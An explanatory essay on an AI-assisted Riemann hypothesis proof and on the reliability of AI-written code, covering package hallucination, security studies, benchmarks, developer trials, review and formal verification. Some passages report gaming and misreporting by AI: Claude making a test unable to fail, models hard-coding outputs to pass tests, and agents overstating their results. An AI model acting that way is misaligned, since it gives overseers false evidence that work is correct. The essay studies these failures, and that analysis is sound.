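Many mathematicians were also unhappy that the proof gave them little understanding. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that the point of mathematics is to learn why something is true, and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Both comments appear in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Terence Tao of UCLA appreciated the progress but said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it so far, and compared the method to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express's *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

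The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can understand and share. A proof has traditionally let each mathematician check the reasons without trusting anyone. The Riemann argument is 17 million lines long, so everyone has to trust the software. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians value, but it is mostly an argument about the goals of mathematics. Whoever writes the readable version will be explaining an argument that Claude helped to find.

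The shortened versions partly address the complaint. Besides deleting unused code, Sernau's team expanded the definitions into one long argument, looked for steps to merge across the old file boundaries, and replaced some parts with different arguments. Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation, with direction and suggestions from people, so the model could apparently help simplify the proof as well as produce it. Nobody has yet read even the short version in full, and no mathematical paper accompanies it.

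Claude's summer result shows that understanding can come later. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* recounts how Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed the result by a more intuitive route and then went beyond it. He compared Claude's approach to excavating a treasure with big machines, when an archaeologist would dig carefully to learn how it got there. In that case, a person had to supply the explanation. Claude's own writing can also be an obstacle to understanding. In August, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, settling an old question in geometry. Claude wrote the accompanying paper of nearly 100 pages, which the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written".

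Marcus had also not heard of any new techniques or concepts in the Riemann proof. Alpöge's account of the theta lifts suggests there is at least one, but he says he doesn't fully understand that part. Rubinstein's exposition should make this easier to judge.

### A field with a referee

Marcus thinks the resources behind the proof matter most. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of code that hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, wrote over several years. No such library exists for biology, business or robotics. Marcus sees the proof as confirming his prediction that verifiable methods would help mathematics most.

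Marcus's argument about the library is weaker than his argument about the checker. According to an analysis of the original code reported by ITHome, the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. In the rest, Claude and Alpöge built the tools the argument needs, including much established theory that the library, Mathlib, lacked. A missing library is therefore less of a barrier than Marcus suggests, at least where people have already worked out the theory on paper.

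Formal checking is also used outside mathematics. Microsoft began Lean in the early 2010s to verify software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and Lean FRO notes that Microsoft now uses it on production cryptographic code. But people can't state exactly what counts as success in law and medicine, as they can in mathematics and software, and a larger Lean library would not change that. None of the year's mathematical results answers this part of the objection.

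### Deep Blue and Move 37

The proof reminds Marcus of 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. People expected the machine to change the world, but its brute-force approach, though impressive, was useful for little besides chess.

The comparison with Deep Blue describes the excitement better than it describes the systems. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second with chips designed for chess, and could only play chess. Claude is a general language model that many people use to write software. The October results also covered hundreds of problems with one model and often one prompt, which no chess machine could have attempted. Alpöge's description doesn't sound much like brute force either. There are far too many possible proofs to try in turn, and a suggestion such as a chain of √X theta lifts greatly narrows the search.

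Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, instead compares the proof with Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators took the move for a mistake before they saw how strong it was. The comparison captures the surprise in Alpöge's account, but it does not address the question of generality, because AlphaGo was as specialised as Deep Blue.

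Marcus's claim can also be read as saying that the skill is narrow, even if the model is general. The model may have become superb at proofs through training that did little for its other abilities. The physics gains Yang measured are some evidence of transfer, but they were small. Marcus also points out that the proof barely moved Anthropic's share price. This is weak evidence either way, since investors care about profit and a theorem about primes would earn little, whoever proved it.

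### The search for high-ranking curves

One famous search did look like brute force. An elliptic curve is an equation such as

y² = x³ + 17

and mathematicians want to know which fractions solve it. Two solutions are (−2, 3) and (2, 5). The straight line through them meets the curve at a third point, (1/4, 33/8), which is another solution. Drawing more lines and reflecting points produces infinitely many solutions, and on this curve every solution in fractions comes from those two starting points. The curve therefore has rank 2. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high.

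Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record rose by one over the next 18 years. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. According to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, they used a fairly simple prompt that stated the task and the format for the answer. Since then people using AI have found thousands more curves of rank at least 30, and three of rank at least 32.

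On 19 November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* used this race as an example of AI's current limits. All the new curves come from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which slices a particular surface to find promising candidates. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist who has led much of the search, estimates that he and others have gone through about 10^19 curves. Searching more of them may raise the record again but cannot show whether ranks have a limit. The mathematician Blair Butler thinks settling that question would take a new idea, and Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

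This is good evidence that fast progress on a problem can happen without new ideas, but weaker evidence of a lasting limit. People have not found the missing idea either, and Li has discovered several other surfaces that work as well as Elkies's. The day after Quanta's article appeared, Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, for which Claude had helped find the kind of idea that the rank searches lacked.

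### New answers, new methods and general intelligence

A model cannot have copied these proofs from its training data if nobody had written them before, which rules out the simplest version of the claim that language models only recall. The claim that they only blend solutions to similar problems also seems much less plausible when experts had failed to solve the problem for 167 years.

Models may still only recombine known techniques and never invent one. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both decades old. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that the hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas. If Alpöge's account is right, the proof makes a connection of this kind. Human mathematicians win prizes for finding such connections, so recombining techniques in this way does not show a lack of intelligence. It is not known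 whether a model can create a new area of mathematics, and there is no sign of one in the rank searches.

The results also don't establish that models reason about mathematics better than every person. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a separate 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. He says it is far from ready and has many problems, but he began showing it to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement.

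Whether the results show general intelligence depends on the definition. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, they count in the models' favour but cover only a small part of the range of environments it considers, as LeCun's remark about driving illustrates. Under Chollet's, the question is still open because OpenAI has not disclosed how much practice the model behind the October papers had.

Forecasters who expected mathematics to hold out longer were badly wrong. In October Tao did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, and forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected one around 2035 just before the announcement, according to Mowshowitz. Their error is a reason to distrust confident predictions that a particular ability is out of reach, though it is less clear how far this applies to work without a checker, where progress has been slower. The proof also cannot settle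 the dispute over architecture while the design of Claude's network is secret. If the design is close to an ordinary transformer, proving the Riemann hypothesis did not require a new architecture.

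## How reliable AI-written code is

The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, but very little everyday software comes with such a proof. People usually judge a program by running it, testing it and reading it, and they can still miss faults. Critics of language models expect AI-written code to have many faults, with each limit they describe leading to a particular kind.

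### Four faults in an invoice program

Suppose the company with the billing assistant has a small invoicing program. A function called `payment_days` returns 30 for most customers, and two files use it. A manager asks a model to count payment terms in working days instead of calendar days. The model edits one file and leaves the other alone:

```
# invoices.py (edited by the model)
from workday_tools import add_working_days

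def due_date(invoice):
    return add_working_days(invoice.sent, payment_days(invoice.customer))

# reminders.py (unchanged)
def reminder_date(invoice):
    return invoice.sent + timedelta(days=payment_days(invoice.customer) + 7)
```

The model's code imports `add_working_days` from `workday_tools`, which should be a package, a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install by name. Suppose nobody has published a package with that name. Many real packages have similar names, so each token was a reasonable guess even though the whole name is wrong. A model that always answers will sometimes make up a package name, as it does with birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument.

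The reminders are now wrong as well. Thirty working days are six weeks, or 42 days in total, but `reminders.py` still counts calendar days. It sends the reminder on day 37, five calendar days before the payment is due, and nothing crashes. If models are bad at tracking state, we would expect this kind of mistake when one part of a program depends on another part far away. But an agent that never opened `reminders.py` would make the same mistake, however good it was at tracking state.

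When the installation fails, the model writes its own function and treats Monday to Friday as the working week. This company's contracts count Tuesday to Saturday, when its warehouse is open. Anyone who thinks models blend remembered solutions would expect this error, since most published examples use Monday to Friday. The error is also easy to miss because both weeks have five working days, so 30 working days from a Wednesday end on the same Wednesday under either rule. A three-day term from that first Wednesday should end on Saturday, but the program ends it on Monday.

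A reviewer corrects the model's rule that deliveries run Monday to Friday. A month later, someone asks for a delivery schedule in a new session, and the model uses Monday to Friday again because its weights have not changed and nobody added the correction to the prompt.

People also make all four mistakes, so one example in AI-written code doesn't show that a limit of the model caused the mistake. More useful evidence is how often models make these mistakes, under what conditions, and whether newer models make fewer.

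### Invented packages

Researchers have measured invented package names more carefully than the other three faults. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. The models made up 205,474 different names. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models.

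An invented package name usually just causes an error, but attackers can also exploit it. In what security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker asks models for code, notes the package names they invent, and publishes malicious packages under those names. A developer who later installs one of these packages at a model's suggestion runs the attacker's code.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live package registries in November. The table gives the share of package mentions that the models invented.

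| Model | Python | JavaScript | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% |

DeepSeek's model is open, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among leading developers. The commercial models have hardly improved. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in 2024, invented 3.59% of the packages in its code, almost exactly the rate of the best model here.

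The rates were also higher where one would expect more guessing. Across the five models, they were 2.3% to 3.1% on questions people had asked on the programming site Stack Overflow, and 4.8% to 5.4% on questions a language model had made up. Churilov cautiously suggests that the made-up questions are less like the training data.

These figures probably overstate the problem for someone using a leading agent in late 2026. The models had no tools, two of the five were small, inexpensive versions, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can choose another, though *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. Newer models may also guess less. Google's own tests found more than two thirds fewer hallucinations in Gemini 4 Argon, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, but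 that figure covers hallucinations of all kinds, not just packages.

Counts of invented package names can include correct code by mistake. For example, a Python program that uses the package PyYAML contains the line `import yaml`, and a check for a package called "yaml" would flag it. Errors like this are largely why earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher.

The study has no human baseline, because nobody gave people the same questions. Attackers have exploited people's mistyped package names for more than a decade. But typing errors vary, whereas all five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach customers of several companies. Such attacks seem to be rare so far. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, and at least one of those packages contained malware. At least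 23 other names that models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

### Security flaws

In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 programming tasks in which security mistakes are common. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. The study did not test human programmers on the same tasks.

Songwen Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 4 Sonnet, working as an agent, on 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. Its code worked in 61% of cases but was both working and secure in only 10.5%, so about five in six of the working solutions had a security flaw. This shows that code can pass ordinary tests and still be insecure. The result can't show that the model is worse than human programmers, because the researchers deliberately picked requests for which the original programmers had written vulnerable code.

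In a fairer comparison, Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues (2023) had 58 students write a program in C, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assisted students introduced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. However, the students were not professionals, and the assistant was far weaker than any current one.

Several tests from 2026 measure whether models can repair flaws in code. On CWE-bench v1, six leading models scored between 55% and 68%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes another test, CyberGym-E2E, in which the strongest agents fixed about 80% of the flaws that researchers had pointed out. When the newest models had to find a flaw themselves, they found and fixed one about 60% of the time. Some fixes passed the tests but were not clean.

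Repair rates do not measure how often the same models introduce flaws in new code. They do suggest that a lack of knowledge is not the main cause of those flaws, since a model that can fix most flaws it is shown must have learned a good deal about them. A more likely cause is that nobody asked the model to check for flaws. Tests for a new feature usually check that the feature works, and a model trained to pass such tests gets no reward for making the code secure.

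### Changes in real projects

A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers accept (merge) or reject. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou studied 25,264 pull requests that coding agents submitted to open-source projects between May and July 2025. Maintainers merged about 81%, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). In 79% of cases, though, one developer both reviewed and edited the agent's code, so the merge rate often also reflects a person's corrections. Raida and Hou did not track what happened afterwards, such as bug fixes or reversions.

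Miku Watanabe and colleagues (2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to pull requests written by people. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the human ones. The gap is modest, but merge rates are an imperfect measure of reliability, because maintainers reject changes for many reasons besides faults and merge some faulty ones.

Hao He and colleagues compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced more code at first, but the increase soon faded. Warnings from tools that scan code for likely faults rose by about 30% and stayed high, and the code became about 40% more complex. Not every warning is a real defect, and a project that grows faster will collect more warnings. Still, this is better evidence of harm to quality than a merge rate, because it has a comparison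 group and covers a longer period.

Google's own figures suggest the opposite. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview that engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed a third fewer in the first four weeks after the company gave them Argon, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. If he meant the number of reversals, the rate per change fell by almost half (0.67 / 1.3 ≈ 0.51). If he meant the rate, it fell by a third. Either would be a large improvement, but Google had no comparison group, and many faults take longer than four weeks to appear.

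To test whether training on a company's own code helps, Google researchers trained a model on a trillion tokens of internal material, including code reviews and the edits that fixed failed builds. In a controlled, blind trial with 29,000 developers, the share of AI-written lines still unchanged after 14 days was 16.8% higher than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to HeadTopics' *Google、自社LLMでAIコード作成比率75%超えの開発効率革命*. This is only a rough measure of quality, because a line can survive when nobody has noticed it is wrong. But if the Monday-to-Friday error comes from a model's unfamiliarity with a company's habits, the result is some evidence that more training can reduce such errors without a new architecture.

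None of these studies sorts faults by cause, so they don't show how many come from distant dependencies or forgotten corrections. The best evidence on these two causes is less direct, such as Kraus and colleagues' test of tracking variables in code and the board game in which Epoch AI saw agents repeat their mistakes.

### Benchmark scores

The best models solved about a third of the problems in a standard programming benchmark in mid-2024 and about 95% two years later, according to the Gradient Institute, which warns that such scores are not the same as reliability in real work. The figures match those for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects.

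In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected some correct solutions. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description didn't mention. A model that solves 475 of the 500 problems must therefore pass at least 57 of the 82 with faulty tests. It might do so by luck, by guessing what the original programmer would have done, or because it has memorized the published solution. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes.

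The tests can also be too lenient. METR asked maintainers of three of the projects to review AI-written solutions that had passed, along with human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written ones. After adjusting for that strictness, METR estimated that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written ones. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

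Tests can reduce the problem of remembered answers by using recent material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack known security flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop may be partly because the model remembered answers to the original test and partly because the newer flaws were harder. Newer coding tests also leave more room for improvement. Google reports that Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026).

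*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested agents on a truly unfamiliar task, inventing a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent research paper they had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The paper's answer to its title was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The result fits the prediction that models fall back on familiar solutions. However, the test covered only one technique, and the human baseline was a successful paper, which most researchers with the same goal and a few thousand dollars would probably also fail to match.

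### Whether AI makes developers faster

Faults take time to find and fix, so the time a task takes is an indirect measure of reliability. METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. One participant, Domenic, submitted 19 tasks of up to two hours each, including updates to a URL parser, and wrote a report on every one.

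Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its code. Most of them used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models.

A second trial began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the original developers 18% less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI having no effect on completion time.

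METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

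It was also hard to measure the time spent on tasks and to compare work done with and without AI. Developers who run several agents often do something else while they wait, so they find it hard to say how long a task took. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and testing, differed depending on whether they had used AI. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, but the trial can't establish how much faster, and it did not measure the faults left in the finished code.

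### What Google's 88% means

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, gives the share of pull requests at Google DeepMind that developers handed entirely to an agent. That share rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), so a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The same Google report puts the share of DeepMind's production code written by AI at more than 75%. The two figures are compatible because one measures the amount of code and the other the number of changes. If an agent writes 90 lines of a change and a developer writes ten, the change is 90% AI-written but still belongs to the 88%.

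Developers may step in for reasons other than faulty code, such as to explain what the change is for, choose between two acceptable designs or do part of the work alone, so the 88% is not a rate of faults. The remaining 12% are not free of faults either. People review every change before release, and Google has not published how many problems they find in the changes that agents make alone. The figure does show that developers at one of the best-equipped companies rarely leave a whole change to an agent, though the share they do leave grew by more than half in five months.

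Other evidence suggests that faults are one of the reasons. Argon solves only about half of the tasks in an internal DeepMind test. At OpenAI, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Both companies want agents to do more research, so they have little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

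### Reliability without intelligence

Even if language models are not intelligent, it does not follow that their code is unreliable. Compilers, which translate programs from the language a person writes into instructions that a processor can run, are reliable, and nobody calls them intelligent. Programmers trust them so completely that they almost always look for a bug in their own code first. The bug is usually there, although Xuejun Yang and colleagues found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers in 2011 by feeding them random programs. Compilers are reliable because their task is exactly defined and developers have spent decades correcting them.

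Language models can also do well at translating code from one language to another, which resembles a compiler's work. Argon agents rewrote 32,000 lines of Google's video decoder libgav1 in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The new decoder produces identical video and runs 2.7 times as fast as an earlier Rust version, Help Net Security reports. The agents had an existing program that showed exactly what the output should be. Google is more careful with a larger rewrite, over 800,000 lines for the core of its Fuchsia operating system, which is still going through audits and tests.

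Intelligent programmers also make serious errors, so one such error doesn't prove that a language model lacks intelligence. In 2012 the widely used security library OpenSSL added a feature written by a programmer who had co-written the feature's specification. The code did not check the length of an incoming message, so an attacker could read passwords and keys from a server's memory. An expert reviewer missed the mistake, and it remained for two years until researchers found it and named it Heartbleed.

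The argument is stronger when a request leaves something out. A compiler would translate the Monday-to-Friday rule correctly, but the company would get the wrong dates. A good programmer might remember that the warehouse opens on Saturdays, or ask about it. An agent that did neither would write unreliable code for this company, however well it knew Python. But a programmer on their first day could easily make the same mistake.

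## Checking AI-written code with tests, review and proof

Before releasing code written by its programmers or models, a company can run tests, have someone review each change and, for the most critical parts, require a proof of correctness. The number of faults that reach users therefore depends on both the writer and the checks.

### How many faults escape

Suppose a model writes 1,000 changes and 1% of them contain a serious fault. That makes ten faults, and a reviewer who catches 90% of them lets one through. But this assumes the reviewer has a fair chance of noticing every fault. If the reviewer shares the writer's blind spot on half of them and misses those entirely, those five escape, and so does a tenth of the other five. The total is 5.5 on average. As a formula,

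escaped faults = N · p · (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))

where N is the number of changes, p the share with a serious fault, s the share of faults in the shared blind spot, and c the reviewer's catch rate on the rest.

| Who checks the 1,000 changes | Serious faults that escape |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| One reviewer with no shared blind spot | 1 |
| One reviewer who shares the writer's blind spot | 5.5 |
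| Two reviewers who both share it | 5.05 |
| One reviewer who shares it and one who does not | 0.55 |

Adding a reviewer with different weaknesses removes nine tenths of the remaining faults, while adding one with the same blind spot removes almost none. Whether the reviewer shares the blind spot can matter more than how good the model writing the code is. A model that put serious faults in 5% of 1,000 changes would produce 50 faulty changes, and a reviewer with no shared blind spot would let five through, slightly fewer than the 5.5 above.

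The figure of one half is only an illustration, but models' blind spots do overlap in practice. The five models in Churilov's study all invented the same 104 package names, so without tools one of them would be unreliable at checking another's imports. People share blind spots too. The expert who reviewed the Heartbleed code overlooked the same missing check as its author.

### Tests

A test runs the program on some input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests catch many faults with little effort. In the invoice program, any test that loads the edited file would fail at once because of the missing package. But an ordinary test covers only a case that its writer thought of. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues point out in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that a developer who does not think to test an unusual case probably did not consider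 it when writing the code either.

The problem is worse when one model writes both the code and the tests. If its code is written for a Monday-to-Friday week, its tests will be too, so the wrong due dates will pass.

Property-based testing relies less on the developer's imagination. The developer states a rule that should always hold, and software generates random inputs to look for one that breaks it. A sensible rule for the invoices is that no reminder goes out before the payment is due. Testing this rule would quickly expose the reminder on day 37, even if the developer had never thought about working days. It would not reveal that the code uses the wrong working week, because reminders can still go out after the due date under either calendar.

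Models can write such rules themselves. Maaz's group had Claude read the code and documentation of more than 100 popular Python packages, infer rules and test the code against them. This produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% of them valid. After Claude scored all the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. In one run, Claude wrapped a whole test in code that catches and discards errors, so the test could not fail. Claude identified the mistake when reviewing its own work, and the corrected test found a bug.

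A program can also pass its tests without doing the job. If the tests use only two invoices, a few lines that return the expected dates for those two will pass. METR's reviewers found such cheating to be a practical concern on its longest tasks. Random inputs and tests the model cannot see make cheating harder. Tests can also be too strict, like many in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to validate one particular change.

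### Human review

Reviewers can catch faults that tests miss, because they can judge whether a change does what the project needs. The estimate that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that pass the tests comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. After adjusting for how strictly the maintainers judged human-written patches, METR found that the share fit to merge was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests.

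Some of the rejected patches passed every test but did not solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so the estimate of one half does not measure how many patches were faulty. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the objections.

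The study's reviewers also rejected nearly a third of the patches that other maintainers had merged, though they were working without the projects' usual automated checks. Standards evidently differ between reviewers, so no real team has a fixed catch rate like the 90% in the example.

The catch rate can also fall as the amount of code grows. If a team goes from 1,000 changes to 2,000 at the same fault rate, and its reviewer's catch rate drops from 90% to 80%, four times as many faults escape. Human checking fell behind in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find security flaws in widely used software with its Mythos models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October the project had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and people had checked about 6,000 of them. Anthropic then launched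 a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves.

This moves the work to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The models' own severity ratings are not a reliable guide to which reports to read first. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* found the severity wrong in 14 of 27 cases, and overstated in 13 of those. These reports concern existing software, but reviewing new changes requires the same scarce people.

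### Review by a second model

A second model can read every change, however many there are. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test of how much such a reviewer catches. Anthropic's researchers gave models old versions of four software projects, including the database SQLite, with 21 known logic bugs. A logic bug, such as the wrong due date, breaks a rule that the program should follow but may not cause a crash. A model got credit for a bug only if it supplied an input that made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently.

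The table shows how many bugs Claude Mythos 5 found, first when given only the code and then when also given the rule the code had to obey.

| Method | Code alone | Code and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Attempting an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |

The model missed ten bugs when it had to work out the rule and one when it was given the rule. Part of the improvement may have come from each rule pointing the model towards one bug. Even so, a team can apparently improve an AI review a good deal by writing down what its code should do. A reviewer told about the Tuesday-to-Saturday week would have little trouble with the invoice program.

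Newer models found more bugs from the code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory probably explains some of the improvement, because Opus 5 and later models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, results still improved clearly, from none for Sonnet 4.5 to one for Opus 4.5 and five for Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 found a larger share of the other bugs, ten of twelve.

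Each model had three attempts per bug and up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, and one success was enough, so the scores don't reflect false alarms. The 21 bugs came from existing open-source projects, some dating back to 2016, and most were probably human mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a model overlooks faults that it or a similar model would write. Checking code with a model from a different company may reduce the overlap between the faults one model writes and those the other misses, but the shared package names suggest that some will remain.

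A check that works differently is safer. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, reports in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* that formal verification exposed bugs Claude Opus 4.8 had missed even at a high effort setting. This is a company's account of its own work, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

### A specification with a hole in it

In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a proof checker such as Lean examines every step. Unlike tests, which try only some inputs, a proof covers every input the specification describes.

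An unreliable model can still be useful for writing proofs. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it does not matter if a model hallucinates part of a proof, because the proof checker will reject the invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine millions of lines of proof.

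The weak point is the specification. Take a program that sorts a list of numbers, and suppose the specification requires only that the output never decreases:

output[i] ≤ output[i + 1] for every pair of neighbours

The following program meets it:

```
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list has no neighbouring elements, so no pair is out of order, and the proof is valid even though the program is useless. Checking only the order is an easy mistake to make. Maaz and colleagues illustrate property-based testing with a sorting test that does this, and this program would pass it. The next table adds the missing requirements one at a time and shows the output of a program that meets all the requirements so far.

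| Requirement | Program that meets it | Output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| The output never decreases | Returns an empty list | [ ] |
| It is also as long as the input | Returns only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | Repeats the smallest number | [1, 1, 1] |
| Each number also appears as often as in the input | Must sort correctly | [1, 3, 3] |

With all four requirements, each list has exactly one acceptable output. The specification still sets no limit on running time. If the items were invoices sorted by date, two with the same date could also appear in either order. Most business software has far more requirements than a sorting program. An invoice specification needs a definition of a working day, and if a model defines it as "Monday to Friday" without excluding public holidays, code proved to meet the specification will still get some dates wrong.

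### Proofs for existing software

Until recently, formal verification was too much work for nearly all software. The standard example is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls the hardware), which took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs that Claude had written in a few weeks, covering 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that verification is no longer impractical for most projects.

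The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, each theorem states that a compiled test program will finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could never try all of these inputs, because there are roughly 10^154,000,000 of them. The proof checker Rocq, which does the same job as Lean, accepted the proofs. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs that made the theorem false.

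The guarantees apply only to programs that run a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and they assume that the researchers' model of the processor and of Linux is accurate. They cover only the parts of each library that the tests reach. Above all, a library that returns wrong answers without crashing satisfies all of these theorems, and so would the faulty invoice program once its missing package was replaced.

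Claude's few weeks of work therefore can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years, although the effort needed has fallen. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, which is much more than never crashing. Part of their time also went into developing tools and methods. Claude's proofs didn't need a new description of what each library is for, because almost everyone wants programs not to crash and the existing tests supplied the rest.

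Google DeepMind attempted a harder kind of proof in November. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, directly for the machine code that runs on a phone's processor. One property is that past messages stay secret even if an attacker later obtains the keys on a device. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

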